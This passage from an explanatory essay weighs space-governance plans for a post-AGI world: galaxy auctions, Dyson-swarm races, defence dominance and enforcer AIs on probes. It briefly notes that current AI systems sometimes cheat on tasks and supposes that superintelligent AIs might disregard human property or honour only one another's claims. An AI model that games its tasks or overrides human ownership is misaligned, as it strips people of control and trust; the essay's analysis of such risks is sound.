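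80,000 Hours' *Space governance* doubts that delay alone will work, because delay may require more agreement between governments than anyone can get. It favours settling in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. MacAskill is open to both approaches in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*. Governments could make "seizers keepers" clearly illegal, or they could assume that the present rules will collapse once space becomes valuable and design better ones.

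The most detailed plan for dividing space is *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Governments then divide up the resources of space, and in the epilogue, people receive claims that they can sell. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved this part out of the main text because it worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers.

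A market for galaxies would be odd. There are roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If people exchanged all of those assets for all of the galaxies, the average galaxy would cost about $25,000.

If people can sell their claims, the claims might soon belong to a few buyers. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up controlling the companies. This is evidence that it is risky to hand out assets before people know what they are worth. Governments could ban sales, but then someone with no interest in a distant galaxy couldn't trade their claim to it for something useful on Earth.

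A fixed division also affects what people do beforehand. If shares will depend on wealth or bargaining power on a certain date, everyone has a reason to gather as much as possible by then, and to oppose safety measures that might slow them down. A supplement to the plan accepts that people might spend the intelligence explosion competing for advantage when they should be cooperating to reduce its dangers. Fishing crews had the same incentive when managers based quotas on past catches, although the evidence on how much it changed their behaviour is mixed.

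Equal shares per person would remove much of this incentive, provided that nobody could create extra people, such as digital copies of themselves, before the count. The supplement also discusses releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. This would be closer to the long reflection than a single auction, because it would leave most of the decisions to people who had more time to think. But people would still have reason to prepare for each release, as they did for the land openings in Oklahoma.

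### Whether property would survive

Some critics think all these plans too readily assume that ownership will last. Ownership depends on somebody with the power to enforce it, and a superintelligent AI might be more powerful than any government and have no reason to honour human records of who owns what. Even an AI that cared about people might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

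Defenders of the plans reply that companies already train AI systems to follow written instructions, including instructions to obey the law. If that training still works on far more capable systems, courts and property could survive because nobody takes the trouble to replace them. But current systems sometimes cheat on tasks despite their instructions, and nobody can yet test whether the training would work on a superintelligence.

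Another reply comes from biology, where John Maynard Smith showed how animals without laws can come to respect possession. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to each of two equal rivals, and the loser of a fight suffers harm of 30. Each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, so fighting yields −10 on average. An intruder therefore does better to retreat and get nothing when others defend what they hold. But if the intruder is certain to win and would suffer harm of only 2 in the fight, it gains 8 by attacking.

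A superintelligent AI might be a strong intruder on people's property, but it would be evenly matched with other AIs. AIs might respect human property to avoid weakening a rule that protected their own. Or they might respect only one another's claims, as European governments did when they partitioned Africa.

### Whether Earth would settle the matter first

Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, describes three stages of competition in which one party could gain control of Earth, then the solar system through a Dyson swarm, and then the galaxy. He thinks the first two matter far more than the third, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could launch more probes than anyone else and stop rivals from leaving the solar system. He guesses that competition on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future and competition for the Sun nearly all the rest.

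Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that growth on Earth might be enough to decide who dominates. Sunlight striking the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times the power that people use, enough for energy use to double 13 more times, though in practice heat would stop this growth sooner. A country that grew faster than its rivals during those doublings could be far ahead before anyone had mined an asteroid. Davidson presented this as a current guess that could be wrong.

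Stone answered that a weaker country might go to space because it was losing on Earth, much as France, after its defeat by Germany, sought territory in Africa to make up for what it could not recover in Europe. But if one party has already won on Earth, it faces no race in space, and a pause would depend entirely on what that party wants.

### Scarcity where there is plenty

Twenty billion galaxies would be more than two for every person alive, and a large galaxy has about a hundred billion stars. Rent disappears in a race only if people value what they might miss, and most people would gain little from a second galaxy. Anyone who only wanted a comfortable life would therefore have no reason to rush.

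Someone who wants to live as long as physics allows, or to create as many happy lives as possible, can always use more energy. For such people, even the resources of the reachable universe would be scarce. It would take only a few of them to start a race, though it is conjecture that they would control enough resources to do so.

Closer to Earth there would be less room. The Moon has few ridges with nearly constant sunlight, and the solar system has only one Sun. Stone points out that anyone can shade a rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun, so rivals might keep moving inward until their equipment overheated or melted. Oklahoma had empty farms in the west of the territory while crowds fought over lots beside the railway, and the solar system could well be similar. This part of the argument rests partly on evidence, since surveys have already located the best places on the Moon.

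### Near-equals or one leader

A race needs at least two claimants with a chance of winning. Imagine that two parties' space industries double at the same rate until, between them, they have taken everything available. The one that starts earlier ends up with the following share:

| Doubling time | With a one-year lead | With a five-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% | 67% |
| 1 year | 67% | 97% |
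| 6 months | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1 month | 99.98% | Practically all |

Very fast growth turns a small lead into a large one. In Stone's example, an investor who put $500 million into a self-expanding swarm would be about 80 times ahead after four years, and a rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Stone's model uses invented inputs, but any process that uses its own output to grow will work roughly this way.

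The United States may already be far ahead in getting to space. In a discussion introduced by Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, considered why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. They also discussed whether the United States could keep rivals out of space with the interceptors it plans to put there for its Golden Dome missile defence. The first country to industrialise space would also get more chances to learn from failures and could use materials found in space instead of launching them from Earth.

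In the settling example, a claimant whose costs are far below everyone else's can take its time. An American lead of this size might likewise let the United States pause if it wanted to. MacAskill similarly argues that a country well ahead of its rivals in AI development could slow down at the critical moment. The danger is that such a country would not need to consult anyone else about how to use the resources.

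The comparison with cheap settlers also leaves out war. A country that expects to be locked out can jam signals, hack satellites, dazzle them with lasers from the ground or strike launch sites, all of which Davidson and Parrack discuss. They also discuss whether dominance in space could undermine nuclear deterrence, which would give a rival a reason to act before the lead became complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to exclude others but not to use them. Other governments would have to plan for the possibility that it will use them, just as France once acted on rumours of a British advance towards Timbuktu.

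Each side could gain from a bargain made before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large amount of resources is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it. This is right for anyone who values each additional amount less than the last. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible would value the guarantee and the gamble equally, so a bargain would have to offer something else, such as a lower risk of war.

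### Holding a claim from far away

Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce rights to empty star systems, since the claimants would be travelling at close to the speed of light. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out a similar problem after settlement. If somebody conquered a galaxy, settlers in neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to find out and respond, and those in each galaxy might prefer to leave the response to the others.

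The outcome then depends on whether a colony can defend itself. Space is defence-dominant if holding territory takes fewer resources than conquering it. Stone thinks it probably is, at least between settled stars. A defender has a whole star's energy nearby and can move or rebuild its equipment. An attacker 100 light years away sees the defender as it was a century ago and must wait at least another century to learn whether the attack worked. Stone guesses that a defender would need only about a fifth of an attacker's resources. Nobody has evidence for such a number, though the delays follow from physics.

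Newly arrived colonists would be much weaker. A small probe in an empty system might lose to a better-equipped one that arrived soon afterwards, as Marchand did to Kitchener at Fashoda. Stone thinks this weakness could last about twenty years, until the colony had built a primitive swarm.

Strong defences would make wars between stars less likely but could make the race to reach them worse, because arriving first is worth more if nobody can remove an established colony. A paper claim to a distant galaxy would be worth nothing without someone nearby to enforce it. In the 1880s, governments could trade claims to the African interior because each could send an army within months if another broke the deal.

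### What waiting costs

The expansion of the universe has already put most of what we can see out of reach. *A Map of the Universe* calculates that we can never reach galaxies whose light has a redshift above 1.69, meaning it has been stretched to more than 2.69 times its original wavelength. A radio signal sent now would eventually pass about one in thirty of the stars in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the redshift limit at about 1.8 and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

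More galaxies move beyond our reach all the time, but very slowly. Ord has estimated that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could reach. A signal sent now could reach about 16.5 billion light years, in terms of present distances, and that limit shrinks by one light year each year. The volume within it therefore shrinks by three parts in 16.5 billion each year, or around four galaxies out of 20 billion. Delaying for ten thousand years of reflection would lose about two millionths of the total.

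These numbers are based on good astronomy but, like MacAskill's earlier calculation, they measure the loss to humanity as a whole. For a party that would lose everything if a rival moved first, even a one-in-a-billion chance of that each year would mean an expected loss five times as large as the loss from a year's delay. That party would be right to go ahead unless an agreement made cheating almost impossible or guaranteed it a share.

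A head start matters less over the longest distances. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at 99.1% of the speed of light would get there some 2,500 years before one travelling at 99%, so anybody who waited a century to build the faster probe would still arrive about 2,400 years earlier. For the nearest star, the same improvement saves less than two days. While probes are still improving, claimants therefore have a reason to delay leaving for other galaxies, but little reason to delay claiming the planets or nearby stars. Once the technology reaches its limits, leaving even a day earlier could decide who arrives first.

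Most people and companies don't think on these timescales. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit is worth half as much if it arrives 14 years later. Energy from space might fund medical treatment or end poverty, so a pause would harm people who would die in the meantime. A ban that covered only other stars would avoid most of this harm.

### Promises that AI could check

Treaties have usually depended on inspectors, satellites and informers. Advanced AI could examine far more data and might be able to inspect a factory without revealing its owner's secrets. MacAskill expects the United States and China each to find out fairly quickly if the other speeds up its AI development. They would then face the same choice repeatedly, and each could respond to what the other had done, as cooperating countries do in the fish war.

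*AI 2040* would start by having both governments watch the few factories that make advanced chips and move existing chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. These estimates use real production and sales records, but nobody has tried to find the chips.

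Alexander does not think such a deal could last long. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. Dangerous AI will also need fewer chips as methods improve, which will make it easier to hide. He concludes that the two governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. That could leave time for a few years of reflection with AI's help, but not for several centuries of it.

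Stone suggests that a company could hide the beginnings of a swarm by claiming to mine asteroids, since thin collectors seen edge-on would be almost invisible from Earth and some asteroids would be behind the Sun. He is only about 20% confident that anyone could manage this, and even then not for long. It would require a research programme larger than the one that put people on the Moon, and governments can see every large rocket launch. If there were thousands of mines and launches, they would be harder to interpret, because a legal mine would use much of the same equipment as an illegal swarm.

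A broken promise would also be hard to punish once a probe had left the solar system. Under the nightwatchman proposal, every departing probe would therefore have to carry an enforcer, an AI that remained more powerful than anything the colonists built. It would stop them from seizing other people's systems, destroying other civilisations or causing enormous suffering. No further probe could leave without a copy. The rules could also limit the resources used for speed, to prevent the waste in Hanson's model, and the enforcers could accept later changes that everyone had voted for.

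Forethought lists serious objections to its own proposal. The first set of rules might be bad and very hard to change, and a flaw shared by every copy of the AI could endanger every colony. The AI would also have to watch all large factories and many computers. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task, which no one can give for today's AI systems.

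The proposal also works only if somebody can stop the first probe that leaves without an enforcer, and a government able to do that already controls the way out of the solar system. Others would have to trust that government, or share control with it, before the first launch. Soldiers similarly guarded Oklahoma's start line to keep people from entering early, and some Sooners still got through.

### Who could be harmed

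Astronomers have found no sign of life on the asteroids or around other stars, whereas people already lived in Africa and Oklahoma when outsiders claimed the land. This is the most important difference between the cases, though the evidence for it is thin beyond the solar system. Hanson's model even allows planets like ours to survive untouched in regions that other civilizations have already passed through, so the lack of visible signs does not prove that nobody is there.

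A race could still harm people on Earth. A complete Dyson swarm would block our sunlight unless its owners left a gap or sent the energy back. Even a partial swarm could make its owner so powerful that other countries would stay independent only if the owner allowed it. The Native nations of Oklahoma lost land to a government they could no longer resist, and most of humanity might be in a similar position.

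Colonists could also create the inhabitants of the places they claim. If digital minds can feel, somebody with a star's energy could make vast numbers of them suffer. If territory in space is also easier to defend than to attack, it would be hard for anyone to help them. Both conditions are conjectures. Stone also lists disasters that one reckless colony might inflict on everybody, including a collapse of the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. Physicists do not know whether anyone could cause such a collapse.

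Finally, some people would have no part in the decision, as African governments had none at Berlin. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China design the controls on AI, and the rest of the world joins later in return for a share of the benefits. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".
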